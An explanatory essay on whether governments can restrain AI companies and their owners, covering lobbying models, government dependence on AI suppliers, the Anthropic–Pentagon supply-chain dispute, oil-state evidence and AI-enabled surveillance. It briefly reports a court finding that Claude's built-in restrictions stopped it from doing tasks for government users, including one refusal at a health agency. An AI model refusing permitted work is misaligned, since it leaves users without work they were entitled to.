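AI companies may also use better models than they sell. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, so for seven months it had a model that no regulator could buy. Such a lead matters little for sorting emails, which released models can do well, but it matters more when a company is looking for a strategy that regulators have not thought of, or when the model itself is the source of the company's market power. A government could narrow this lead by requiring companies to give government testers access to models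 as soon as company staff start using them.

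## Would governments act against AI companies they depend on?

A law that gives regulators early access to AI models works only if politicians pass it and officials enforce it against companies that object. Private wealth can weaken their will to do so by funding political activity, giving the government a stake in the companies' success, or supplying things it cannot easily replace.

### Political money

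When the rich offset citizens' formal gains by investing in informal power, elections can continue while economic policy still favours the elite. Acemoglu and Robinson (2008) call this a "captured democracy" in *Persistence of Power, Elites, and Institutions*.

A simplified version of their model shows how this happens. Suppose a group of rich people will gain G if a tax bill fails, and spends x on lobbying and campaigning against it. A political reform, such as stricter rules on donations, forces the group to spend an extra h before its money has any effect. With all amounts in millions of dollars, let its chance of winning be:

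p = 1 − e^(−(x − h)/100)

The group chooses its spending, x, to maximise its expected gain, pG − x. Its best choice is x = h + 100 ln(G/100), which makes its chance of winning, p, equal to 1 − 100/G. The reform doesn't change this chance, because the group spends h more to offset it. The group gives up only if h is so large that fighting would cost more than it is worth.

| Gain at stake | Extra cost from reform | Best spending | Chance of winning |
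|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | none | $230 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $200 million | $430 million | 90% |
| $1 billion | $700 million | nothing | 0% |
| $10 billion | $700 million | $1.16 billion | 99% |

In the model, small reforms therefore cost the rich money without changing the outcome, while a large one can work. Automation would raise the stakes, so a reform that is large enough today might be too small later. The model assumes citizens cannot respond by organising better, which makes it too pessimistic for a country with strong parties or unions. But the model fits California's billionaire tax, which failed after opponents spent heavily against it.

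*Towards a Political Theory of the Firm* (Zingales, 2017) names the loop between market power and political power after the Medici family of Florence. England's East India Company received a 15-year trading monopoly in 1600. It kept at least part of that monopoly until 1833 by lobbying, paying bribes and lending the Treasury £3.2 million.

Companies often spend surprisingly little on lobbying. Google spent $16 million in 2014, or 0.02% of its revenue. Zingales suggests that small sums can buy a lot of influence when the opposing public is disorganised, and that the prospect of a good job can sway officials without any payment. He would therefore judge corporate power by what companies get from government rather than what they spend.

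That makes the theory hard to disprove, since almost any favourable decision can count as evidence for it. Zingales wonders, for example, whether Google's 427 visits to the Obama White House helped persuade the Federal Trade Commission to drop a case against it. If they did, the protection was temporary, because the Justice Department later sued Google over search and won.

AI companies have quickly built up their political spending. OpenAI's federal lobbying grew from $260,000 in 2023 to about $3 million in 2025, when Meta spent about $26 million. Much more went into the 2026 midterm elections:

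- Leading the Future, a group that opposes strict state AI laws, said it had raised $125 million by the end of 2025. Its main backers were the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.
- Meta planned to spend $65 million on state races.
- Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, which supports candidates who favour AI safeguards.

These figures date from early in the campaign, so the final totals were probably higher. The companies were at least partly fighting each other, which should make it harder for the industry to capture Congress. But they were arguing mainly about safety rules, and a tax on the owners of AI companies would give them more reason to work together.

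In *Oligarchy, State, and Cryptopia*, Cohen argues that some technology billionaires want favourable rules and are also trying to rebuild public institutions in forms they can control. Her main example is the Department of Government Efficiency, which Elon Musk led in 2025 after spending more than $250 million to help elect Donald Trump. In her account, they want a strong state because their fortunes depend on one. If she is right, they might welcome better AI in government, as long as they had a say in how officials used it.

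### When the government gains too

A government may also protect AI companies because it shares their goals. Singh and Reuel (2025) argue in *The Silicon Sovereignty Paradox* that states and AI companies are not simply rivals, since each can strengthen or weaken the other. In China, the government has built DeepSeek's models into public services, and the company censors political topics as the law requires. In the United States, President Trump repealed his predecessor's AI safety order and promoted Stargate, a private plan to invest up to $500 billion in data centres. Singh and Reuel do not measure how much power either side gains, and they acknowledge that a state helped by a company today may later depend on it.

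Economic growth is the most obvious interest that governments share with AI companies. The economist Jason Furman calculated that without investment in computing equipment and software, the US economy would have grown at an annual rate of only 0.1% in the first half of 2025. He added that interest rates would probably have been lower without the AI boom, so other industries would have made up some of the difference. Even so, few presidents would want to risk ending such a boom shortly before an election.

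AI companies can also argue that any rule that slows them down might help their Chinese competitors. Google and OpenAI made this argument when they asked the Trump administration to relax copyright limits on training data. But rivalry with China can also lead a government to restrict its own companies, as the United States did when it limited exports of advanced chips on security grounds. In August 2025, Nvidia and AMD agreed to pay the government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China that it had restricted, in return for export licences.

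The same month, the government took a 9.9% stake in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion, using grants that Congress had already approved for the company. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with Intel's board on most matters, so the stake gave it a financial interest but very little control.

Owning shares in AI companies could make a government less willing to regulate them. If the government owns 10% of a company worth $500 billion and a new rule cuts the company's value by a fifth, the public loses $10 billion on paper. The government already takes 21% of corporate profits in tax, so it already loses some revenue when a rule cuts profits. But share prices change every day, and politicians can boast about them, as Trump did about Intel. A public wealth fund that owned half of every AI company would make this problem much larger.

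There is also a reasonable case for such stakes. Akimitsu points out that competition law cannot reach the most concentrated parts of the AI supply chain, because they are abroad or in the hands of foreign states, so building up domestic suppliers is one of the few remedies left. But a government that has spent billions on a national champion will be reluctant to damage it.

### Renting from the companies

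Governments rent much of their AI from the companies they might need to restrain. In July 2025 the Pentagon signed agreements worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and Musk's xAI. Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle provide the Pentagon's cloud computing under contracts worth up to $9 billion. Initial prices can be very low. In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each offered federal agencies a year of access for $1.

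Zingales explains how a buyer can lose bargaining power after signing a contract. Suppose a tax authority can choose among five AI suppliers. It picks one, spends two years connecting the model to its records and trains 10,000 staff to use it. If the supplier then raises its price, switching suppliers would mean repeating that work. No contract covers every situation, so it also matters who has the right to decide when something unforeseen happens.

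The main danger is losing access to AI rather than paying more for it. Akimitsu notes that an input with a small share of total costs can still stop production if the supply ends. An AI model might cost a tax authority 1% of its budget and still be essential to half of its audits.

SpaceX shows how such dependence can protect an owner. During a public quarrel in June 2025, Trump threatened to cancel Musk's government contracts. Musk replied that SpaceX would retire the spacecraft NASA relied on to take astronauts to the space station, then withdrew the threat within hours. The Wall Street Journal reported in July that officials had reviewed SpaceX's contracts and concluded they could not cancel most of them, because the Pentagon and NASA needed the services. SpaceX has since bought xAI, so the government now depends on the same owner for rockets and AI.

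### Anthropic and the Pentagon

The government was far less cautious with Anthropic. US defence and intelligence agencies had used the company's AI model, Claude, since 2024. Anthropic passed an 18-month security review, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Its terms for military users ruled out lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans.

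In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on autonomous weapons and surveillance. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough to control weapons without people, and that existing law had not anticipated what AI could do in surveillance. It also offered to help the department move to another supplier.

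On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he would label it a supply chain risk or might use the Defense Production Act, which can compel companies to serve national defence. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic as either a danger to national security or essential to it.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its technology, but gave departments such as the Pentagon up to six months to phase it out. Hegseth then announced the supply chain label and barred all military contractors from doing business with the company, even on work unrelated to defence. The Treasury, the State Department and other agencies started dropping Claude within days. Anthropic estimated that the measures could cost it several billion dollars in 2026 revenue.

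The government kept negotiating anyway. On 4 March, the day Anthropic received the formal letter, the department's negotiator emailed the company's chief executive that the two sides were "very close". In April, White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on its new model, Mythos, and the National Security Agency reportedly began using it.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two different laws. The courts reached opposite conclusions.

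| | District court in California | Appeals court in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | 27 August 2026, mostly for Anthropic | 25 September 2026, for the government by 2–1 |
| Law behind the label | A military procurement law | A 2018 supply chain security law |
| Was Claude a security risk? | No: Anthropic could not reach or alter a model once the military had installed it | Yes: built-in restrictions had stopped Claude from doing tasks for government users |
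| Why did the government act? | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

In California, Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process. The procurement law covers adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would. The government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Her ruling left the department free to choose another supplier.

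The appeals court gave the government much more latitude. In April it refused to suspend the label, weighing the "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judicial interference in a war, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Judge Neomi Rao called AI "a fundamental black box" at the May hearing. In September the majority held that the president and the secretary of war must decide how to balance the risks, Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

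Lin made the stronger argument about the risk. If unpredictability alone makes a supplier a threat, the department could use the label against any AI company. She also examined a well-known refusal in detail. It involved a health agency using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem.

The government's supporters have a stronger point about control. Writing for the pro-Trump America First Policy Institute, Thayer (2026) argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier of essential AI should not keep control over its lawful military uses. That is a good reason to end a contract, but it does not justify stopping a defence contractor from using Claude for unrelated work.

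The rulings can stand together because they concern different orders. Lin blocked the government-wide ban and Hegseth's wider boycott, while the appeals court left in place a label that bars the military and its contractors from using Claude in military systems. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the decision exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The court had not announced a decision by 20 November. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to rehear the case because it has reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018.

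The dispute is strong evidence that a government can act against an AI company it uses. Competition made this easier. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers, and OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the ban. A government that depends heavily on AI companies as a group can still punish one of them. A tax or law that hit every leading company at once would be harder to impose, because the government would have no friendly supplier to turn to.

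The government's punishment of Anthropic is much weaker evidence that it would act against concentrated wealth. Officials punished the company for limiting what the state could do, not for being too rich or dominant. Other companies may conclude that they are safe if they give the government what it wants, and such a bargain could leave their economic power untouched.

Anthropic's position was also a problem because, although its two limits may have protected citizens, no voter or legislature had chosen them. A company that can forbid surveillance could also forbid tax officials to use its model to investigate its shareholders. Congress could settle both problems by writing limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons into law and requiring suppliers to support every other lawful use. Until it does, the limits will be set either by a company or by the executive's own view of what is lawful.

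Anthropic had one protection that Yukos lacked in Russia. An American judge blocked most of the measures while the case was under way, and the government obeyed her for more than five months.

### Promises and draft laws in Washington

The government has asked much less of the companies on safety than it asked of Anthropic on military use. On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. Six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) later agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters report *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

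Fixed dates make it easier to see whether the companies have kept their commitments. A president who has already blacklisted one AI company can also put pressure on the others without a law, but that pressure depends on what the president wants. An auditor has a reason to be lenient with a company that hires it. Arthur Andersen, for example, approved Enron's accounts before the energy company collapsed in 2001. The commitments concern safety, so a company could keep them all and still gain market power and political influence.

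A binding law could do more, but the companies are trying to shape that too. In October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that safety advocates considered it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's bill, evaluators of AI models would not need a licence, and the government could block a model only by proving to a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The bill would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic said this wording was "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it.

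The burden of proof could matter most. In the Google case, the government had years to collect evidence and still could not persuade the judge to order a break-up. Proving that a new model is about to cause a catastrophe would be even harder, because the company would hold most of the evidence. But a low burden of proof would let officials block a company's product for political reasons, and Anthropic had just seen how that might happen.

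Companies routinely draft bills, and they often understand the technology better than legislators do. Regulatory capture becomes likely when nobody else has the knowledge or the time to challenge the draft. In this case, the leak let safety advocates object, and the company backed down on at least one point. The advocates could not have objected if the bill had stayed confidential until Congress voted.

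### Governments with no leading AI company

Most countries have no AI company that can compete with the leading American and Chinese ones, so their governments get few of the profits and have less reason to protect the owners. The European Union, for example, has adopted some of the world's strictest rules for technology companies. Its Digital Services Act, which covers harmful content and advertising on large platforms, allows fines of up to 6% of a company's annual revenue. The Digital Markets Act, which limits how dominant platforms treat customers and competitors, allows fines of up to 10%.

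The fines so far have been much smaller. In April 2025 the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act, each about 0.15% of the company's annual revenue. In December it issued its first fine under the Digital Services Act, €120 million against Musk's social network X.

The American government retaliated on the companies' behalf. That month, it threatened to restrict named European firms, including the French AI company Mistral. It also barred a former European commissioner who had championed the digital rules from entering the United States. The Commission had already proposed delaying parts of its AI Act by up to 16 months. European companies had also asked for a delay, so American pressure was not the only reason.

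Canada gave way faster on a tax. The first payments of its 3% levy on large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users were due on 30 June 2025. Trump broke off trade talks over the levy on 27 June, and Canada dropped it two days later. The companies' home government applied the pressure, so the companies did not have to threaten Canada themselves.

Foreign governments also depend on American suppliers. Amazon, Microsoft and Google have about 70% of the European cloud market. In May 2025, the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft denied that it had stopped serving the court, but the court still decided to replace Microsoft's office software with a German alternative.

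A government that worries about losing access can run open models, which anyone may download, on its own computers, where nobody else can switch them off. It would still need foreign chips to expand, and it would have to accept weaker AI if the leading companies kept their best models to themselves. Countries could also act together. If the European Union, Canada, Japan and Britain adopted the same tax, American companies could not easily give up all four markets, and the US government would have to threaten most of its allies at once.

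## Would a government funded by AI profits still answer to its citizens?

A government that managed to tax AI companies heavily, despite depending on them, would gain income that most of its citizens had no part in producing. That could weaken citizens' control over the government. Many social scientists think rulers first shared power with ordinary people because they needed them, and large-scale automation would remove much of that need.

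### Why rulers gave people the vote

In one version of this theory, rulers needed ordinary people to pay taxes, work and fight wars. The sociologist Charles Tilly argued that this dependence made European states more responsive, since people who can withhold money and soldiers can ask for something in return.

Acemoglu and Robinson (2000), in *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, argue that elites extended the vote because of the threat of revolution. In their model, a rich elite governs a poor majority that can revolt only in some years. When revolt is possible, the elite can hand out money, but the poor know that the payments will stop once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote is a more credible promise of redistribution because it lets them set taxes even in years when they can't revolt.

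Suppose a poor household earns $10,000 a year. It would have $14,000 under the taxes that a poor majority would vote for, and $12,500 after a revolution, which destroys part of the economy. If people value next year's income at 90% of this year's, payments made only when revolt is possible are worth this much a year to the household at the moment of unrest:

V = 14,000 − 0.9 × (1 − q) × 4,000

Here q is the chance that revolt is possible in any given year. If q is 30%, V is about $11,500, so the household would do better by revolting and the elite has to extend the vote. If q is 80%, V is about $13,300, which is more than the household would get by revolting, so the elite can keep power by paying.

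A population that is always ready to revolt may get money instead of the right to vote. Acemoglu and Robinson use this idea to explain why 19th-century Germany, which had Europe's largest left-wing party, built a welfare state without becoming a democracy, while Britain and France gave more people the vote.

The British record fits the theory well. In 1831, after years of riots, the prime minister, Earl Grey, told parliament that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". The resulting act still left about 23 million people without a vote. Parliament nearly doubled the electorate in 1867, a year after riots in Hyde Park. Taxes rose from 8% of national product that year to 19% in 1927. Acemoglu and Robinson accept that changing values and rivalry within the elite also mattered, especially when women gained the vote. In later work, Acemoglu, Naidu and colleagues concluded that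 democracy has ambiguous effects on inequality, so keeping the vote would not guarantee that citizens used it to curb the rich.

Automation affects the two versions differently. If rulers shared power because they needed workers and taxpayers, that reason disappears when machines produce most of the income. If they shared it because they feared revolution, the outcome depends on whether people can still revolt. In the example, if automated policing cut the household's income after a revolution from $12,500 to below $10,000, the elite would have no reason to concede anything.

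Acemoglu and Robinson assume in their 2000 model that nobody can take the vote back once it has been granted, so the model cannot show whether people who already have the vote would lose it. But France introduced universal male suffrage in 1848, removed 2.8 million men from the rolls in 1850 and had a coup in 1851. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* allows for such reversals. Redistribution gives the rich a motive for a coup, and the motive is stronger in very unequal societies because democracy costs the rich more there. An automated economy could be more unequal than any Acemoglu and Robinson studied.

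### How automation could loosen the tie

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, apply the resource version of the theory to AI. Their argument about the state runs roughly as follows:

1. Citizens influence the state openly through elections, and less visibly because it needs their taxes, their work and their cooperation.
2. As AI produces more of the national income, tax revenue depends less on educated and productive citizens.
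3. As AI takes over the work of officials, police and soldiers, the state depends less on people who might refuse an order.
4. Ignoring citizens then costs the government little, and elections have to restrain it almost alone.

A government could stop answering to its citizens without anyone planning it. Each government automates because AI is cheaper, or because it fears falling behind a rival that already has. Elections may continue while politicians rely on AI to draft laws too complicated for most voters to follow.

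Zingales describes a loop in which market power and political power reinforce each other. Automation would strengthen it, because citizens whose wages are falling have less money to oppose the companies. A government could interrupt the loop by taxing the companies and paying the money out, but Kulveit and colleagues point out that this gives the state economic leverage over citizens. Someone who lives on a government payment cannot turn to another provider if officials stop it, whereas an employee whose boss dislikes her politics can look for another job. Kulveit and colleagues nevertheless recommend progressive taxes on AI revenue, so their own proposal does not avoid this problem.

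*The Intelligence Curse*, a 2025 essay series by Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine, argues that governments and companies look after people who bring them a return or who can threaten their hold on power. A government that builds a school gets some of the money back when the pupils grow up and pay tax, but it gets nothing back if AI does the work instead. Drago and Laine suggest watching where governments get their money, and will conclude that the curse has begun when ordinary countries' budgets look like those of oil states. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of the average OECD government's revenue in 2022, while oil provides about 30% of Norway's and 75% of Saudi Arabia's.

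Democracies already spend enormous sums on people who will never repay them, which makes the investment argument weaker than it seems. Pensioners do little paid work, yet few politicians dare to cut their pensions, because pensioners vote. So the case for a curse depends mainly on whether citizens could still threaten a government's hold on power.

### The evidence from oil

Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government gets most of its revenue from a resource such as oil instead of from taxes on its citizens' work. Rentier states are the closest existing parallel to a government funded by AI profits.

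Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997, each scored on a 0-to-10 democracy scale. He controlled for income, religion, OECD membership and how democratic each country had been five years earlier. A country whose oil exports were worth about 45% of GDP, such as Kuwait or Nigeria, scored around 1.5 points lower because of its oil. Exports of food and other farm products, which employ more people and bring governments less money, had no such effect.

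Oil did more harm in poor countries. Ross calculated what would happen to a country of 20 million people that began exporting $10 billion of oil a year:

| Income per person before the discovery | Change in democracy score after five years |
|---|---|
| $800 | −0.93 |
| $1,720 | −0.54 |
| $8,000 | −0.16 |

He saw no discernible effect in rich democracies such as Norway and Britain.

Ross then looked for the reasons. Oil money lets a government keep taxes low, so people have less cause to demand a say in how it spends them. It also pays for patronage and soldiers. Case studies from some countries support the link with taxes. Once they had oil, rulers in Kuwait and Qatar became less accountable to merchants. In Jordan, a fall in foreign aid and in money sent home by workers abroad led to stronger demands for representation. But the political scientist John Waterbury found little evidence that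 taxes had produced such demands elsewhere in the Middle East, where heavy taxation led to revolts but not to pressure for democracy.

In Ross's figures, taxes seem to explain only a modest part of oil's effect on democracy. Countries that relied more on taxes were more democratic, but accounting for this reduced the effect of oil by just 17%. The effect of taxes also faded within two or three years. And his measure combined taxes on people with taxes on company profits, so a government funded by corporate tax on AI companies would have counted as one that taxes its society normally. His study therefore supports a general worry about governments with easy revenue more than the specific claim that governments answer to the people who fund them.

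In 2011, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo challenged the idea that oil hinders democracy. Ross had mostly compared countries with one another, but oil states may differ from others in ways unrelated to oil. Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800 to compare each country with its own past, which removes any lasting differences between countries. They found no sign of the effect. Ross's own result had also lost statistical significance when he tried a similar method.

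Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, reanalysed Haber and Menaldo's data and found that whether oil hinders democracy depends on the period. No country produced much oil before 1918, and only four did in 1949, so most of the long record contains little information about oil. Between 1940 and 1980, oil producers became democratic at almost the same rate as other countries. After 1980, countries without much oil became democratic more than twice as often as oil producers, and five times as often as the biggest producers. Ross was defending his earlier conclusion, but the result also holds when each country is compared with its own past.

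Andersen and Ross attribute the change to a shift in who received the oil money. Until the 1970s, seven large Western companies took most of the profit from oil in poorer countries. Governments then nationalised the industry or forced the companies to accept worse terms, and the profits went to the rulers. But communist and military governments were collapsing in the same years, and oil states may have missed that wave of democratisation for other reasons.

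If Andersen and Ross are correct, oil did not noticeably hinder democracy while private companies kept the profits, but began to do so when governments captured them. A government that takes AI profits to check the power of AI companies' owners would be making the same change, and could hinder democracy in the same way.

But this research is mostly about dictatorships that stayed dictatorships. *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (Ross, 2013), a review of the field, found robust evidence that petroleum makes authoritarian governments last longer. That finding is a weaker reason to worry that an established democracy would stop answering to its citizens if it suddenly became rich.

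### Norway and Equatorial Guinea

When Norway found oil in the late 1960s, it had been a stable democracy since independence in 1905. The economist Steinar Holden, quoted by Drago and Laine, points out that it had working courts, honest officials and a press that watched the government. When Equatorial Guinea found its main oil fields in the 1990s, Teodoro Obiang had been in power since a 1979 coup. His small circle controls the oil money, and most people remain very poor.

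Whether democracy or oil comes first seems to matter. Drago and Laine cite a 2019 study by Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those that were already fairly democratic avoided this harm. Oil money apparently strengthens whoever controls the state when it arrives. If voters control the state, they can decide how to share the money. The order is not decisive, though. Venezuela exported oil for decades before becoming a democracy in 1958, then held competitive elections for forty years before sliding into authoritarian rule.

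Norway is also an incomplete test, because around 70% of its government's revenue comes from sources other than oil and the country still needs its people to work. Its example shows that a strong democracy can handle a large extra income, but not that one could survive on that income alone.

Between 1995 and 2014, Oman earned about as much from natural resources per person as Equatorial Guinea, slightly over $8,000 a year, and the same autocrat had ruled it since 1970. Yet deaths of young children in Oman fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010, while in Equatorial Guinea they fell only from 263 to 109. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt, which makes some autocrats spend money on the population. Omanis got health care without gaining control of their government, much like German workers in the 19th century.

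### What could keep a government answerable?

Elections and courts may outlast the conditions that created them. The United States army stopped relying on conscripts in 1973, and nobody lost the vote as a result. Judges, parties and civil servants also have habits and interests that do not change as soon as the economy does. *The Intelligence Curse* concedes that institutions have a great deal of inertia, but argues that incentives outweigh it in the long run. It gives the example of ancient warfare, in which a small elite of charioteers could dominate everyone else while weapons were made of bronze, which was scarce. Power spread more widely once iron, which was plentiful enough to arm whole populations, came into use.

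Such changes took centuries, though, and a democracy could use even a few decades to protect itself. But the existing examples of inertia come from states that still needed most of their people in some way. The American government stopped needing conscripts but not taxpayers, and pensioners live in countries that still need younger people to work. No government has yet been able to do without almost all of its people, so nobody knows how long elections would remain meaningful under one that could.

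A second possibility is to give citizens shares in the automated economy. Trammell and Patel argue that only spreading capital itself would keep "real power" widely distributed. A household with its own shares is safer than one waiting for a payment that officials can reduce. But shareholders still rely on courts to enforce their rights, and Russian courts did not protect the shareholders of Yukos when the government used tax claims to break up the oil company.

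Ownership can weaken the demand for political rights. South Korea redistributed half of its farmland in 1949, and Taiwan redistributed about a quarter between 1949 and 1953, because both governments feared communist revolts. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that the resulting equality helped both countries avoid or delay democracy, since people had less to gain from unrest. Shares would therefore protect citizens best in countries that already have voting rights and independent courts, and might be a poor substitute for either.

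Trammell and Patel also question whether power has to come from work. They say it can come from being necessary for production or from being "sufficient for destruction". People who cannot strike might still disrupt an economy badly enough to force a government to respond. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's theory better than the argument about taxes does, because in that theory the poor majority wins the vote by threatening to revolt, not to stop working.

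Such power could fall to a single reckless person. Trammell and Patel mention that AI could help more people engineer biological weapons, and imagine a worker who threatens to release a virus unless the rich pay him $100,000 a year. They do not recommend this, and want a system in which people have enough power to demand a say but not enough to devastate the world. Unlike a threat to release a virus, a strike works only if many people join, so it roughly reflects how many support the cause. A mass blockade of data centres would share this advantage, but automated police might be able to clear it.

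A government would also have good reason to stop people from acquiring dangerous weapons, and the surveillance this requires would make ordinary protest easier to suppress. Even a successful threat might win people only money, as it did in Germany and Oman. Drago and Laine add that a ruler can withdraw concessions once the threat that forced them has gone. Of the three replies, this one least protects a majority that wants to govern itself, although some capacity for mass disruption would make the other two more secure.

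### Would leaving AI untaxed help?

Taxing AI companies could restrain their owners but also make the government less dependent on voters. Automation itself would cause most of that loss of dependence, so it is a weak argument for taxing the companies lightly. The table shows how the government in the earlier example, which collects 17% of GDP, three quarters of it from labour, would be affected if wages fell from 60% of national income to 20%.

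| | Revenue as a share of GDP | Share of revenue from labour |
|---|---|---|
| Before automation | 17% | 75% |
| After automation, with the same tax rates | 13% | 33% |
| After automation, with higher taxes on owners | 17% | 25% |

Automation alone reduces labour's share of revenue by 42 percentage points, while raising taxes on owners reduces it by only 8. A government that refused to tax the owners would have less money to support people and would still have lost most of its financial dependence on them. Consumption taxes would do little to restore that dependence, because many citizens would pay them with money the government had given them.

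The bargaining theory also suggests that a state answers to whoever can withhold its income. If five AI companies paid most of a country's taxes, they could make demands of the government, as taxpayers once did of kings, and it would be less willing to restrain them. State ownership would take that leverage away from the companies without returning it to citizens, since officials would receive the money directly, as rulers of oil-rich states have done since the 1970s. Spreading the shares among millions of people would help only partly, because the government could tax the companies before they paid dividends. It would then need the cooperation of a few finance departments rather than the shareholders.

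Established democracies still have the advantage Norway had, because their courts, parties and press are in place before most of the money arrives. They also still need their workers. Voters are therefore better able now to set conditions on how a government may use AI profits than they will be once it can fund itself from them.

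## How could AI help a government entrench itself?

A government that could fund itself from AI profits would still have to deal with citizens who protest, vote against it or disobey its orders. Entrenchment, which means using power to become hard to remove, has usually required many people. East Germany's secret police employed about 91,000 people in 1989, roughly one for every 180 citizens, and still could not keep the government in power. AI could do much of the surveillance and help decide whom to punish. Eventually it could also replace the soldiers and officials who might refuse to take part.

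### Facial recognition and protest in China

In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) tested whether facial recognition helps China's government prevent unrest. They collected news reports of 9,267 local protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020. They searched almost three million government contracts and found 28,023 in which police and other security agencies bought from facial-recognition companies. In one 2018 contract, a city police department ordered a system that would cover at least 30 million people.

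Security agencies bought more facial recognition in the three months after local unrest. When unrest rose by one standard deviation (a measure of its usual variation), purchases rose by about 0.2 standard deviations. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so officials seem to have been reacting to it more than preparing for it.

It is harder to tell whether the purchases worked, because police buy the most equipment where they expect the most trouble. A simple comparison could therefore make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues got around this by using the weather, which affects whether people protest but is outside officials' control. They used an algorithm to select from 18 weather measures and predict how much unrest each area would have, taking into account whether there was unrest elsewhere in China that day. They then checked whether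 the same weather led to less unrest where the police already had more facial recognition.

Facial recognition weakened the effect of good weather on protests. If good protest weather adds 20 incidents in an area with an average amount of facial recognition, it adds about 15 in an area with one standard deviation more, and about 10 in an area with a similar increase in both facial recognition and high-resolution cameras. Cameras alone made no difference. Neither did facial recognition bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, which suggests that the effect came from policing and not from better local government in general.

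The estimate for facial recognition alone is not very precise. In two of the four versions of the test, an effect at least this large would have appeared by chance 5–10% of the time. The data also come from news reports in a country that censors its press, although Beraja and colleagues argue that censors have mostly allowed reports of local unrest. Fewer local protests also do not prove that the Communist Party would otherwise have been in danger, and Beraja and colleagues say they do not think China's stability depends mainly on AI.

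The study also found that a year after buying facial recognition, police departments were hiring fewer officers, and more of the new recruits worked at desks. AI companies that won a security contract after a period of unrest were producing about 49% more software two years later, including commercial products, and became three times as likely to start exporting. Spending on repression therefore paid for better AI and gave some technology companies a financial reason to want more repression. A government and the owners of AI companies could become allies in this way, even if the government sometimes punishes individual tycoons, as China has.

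This is good evidence that AI can already help an authoritarian government control protests. It is much weaker evidence about elections, because Chinese protesters could not vote their government out. It also covers only facial recognition. Current language models can read private messages and summarise a person's opinions, which would let the same number of police watch far more people, but we can't tell from the Chinese data how much further that would reduce unrest.

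### Nixon and the tax office

A tax return shows where someone lives, who pays them and often which causes they support. President Richard Nixon wanted to use tax records against his opponents. In 1971 he dismissed the head of the IRS, Randolph Thrower, who had resisted requests for politically motivated audits. According to Tax Notes, Nixon told his aides that Thrower's successor must "go after our enemies and not go after our friends".

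President Nixon chose Johnnie Walters to head the IRS. In September 1972 John Dean, a White House aide, gave Walters a list of people to investigate. Walters replied that acting on it would be "disastrous", according to Time's *More Evidence*, and Treasury Secretary George Shultz told him to do nothing. Walters gave the list to congressional investigators the following year.

The IRS did not always resist. Under pressure from the White House, it audited Larry O'Brien, the chairman of the Democratic Party's national committee, during the 1972 election campaign. The auditors found that he owed a small amount, which he paid, according to The Conversation's *The weaponization of the federal government has a long history*. O'Brien was on the White House's longest list of enemies, yet according to Edwards, a congressional investigation in 1973 concluded that the IRS had not harassed anyone on it.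 Perhaps the investigators did not count an audit as harassment if it found unpaid tax, even though the White House had wanted this one for political reasons.

Nixon's aides understood how useful real tax debts could be. Dean suggested it would look like a coincidence if many Democrats got caught in a new programme to improve compliance. The chief of staff, H. R. Haldeman, proposed pulling Republicans' files as well and not looking at them.

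Better detection would make this kind of abuse easier. Suppose an AI model correctly identifies 100,000 rich people who have underpaid their taxes, half of them opposition supporters. The tax authority has enough staff to audit 5,000. If officials choose 4,000 opposition supporters and 1,000 others, each opposition supporter on the list has an 8% chance of an audit, while everyone else on it has a 2% chance. All 5,000 owe money, so no single case looks unfair. But an opposition supporter on the list could cut her risk by three quarters by changing sides.

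### Tax data and immigration enforcement

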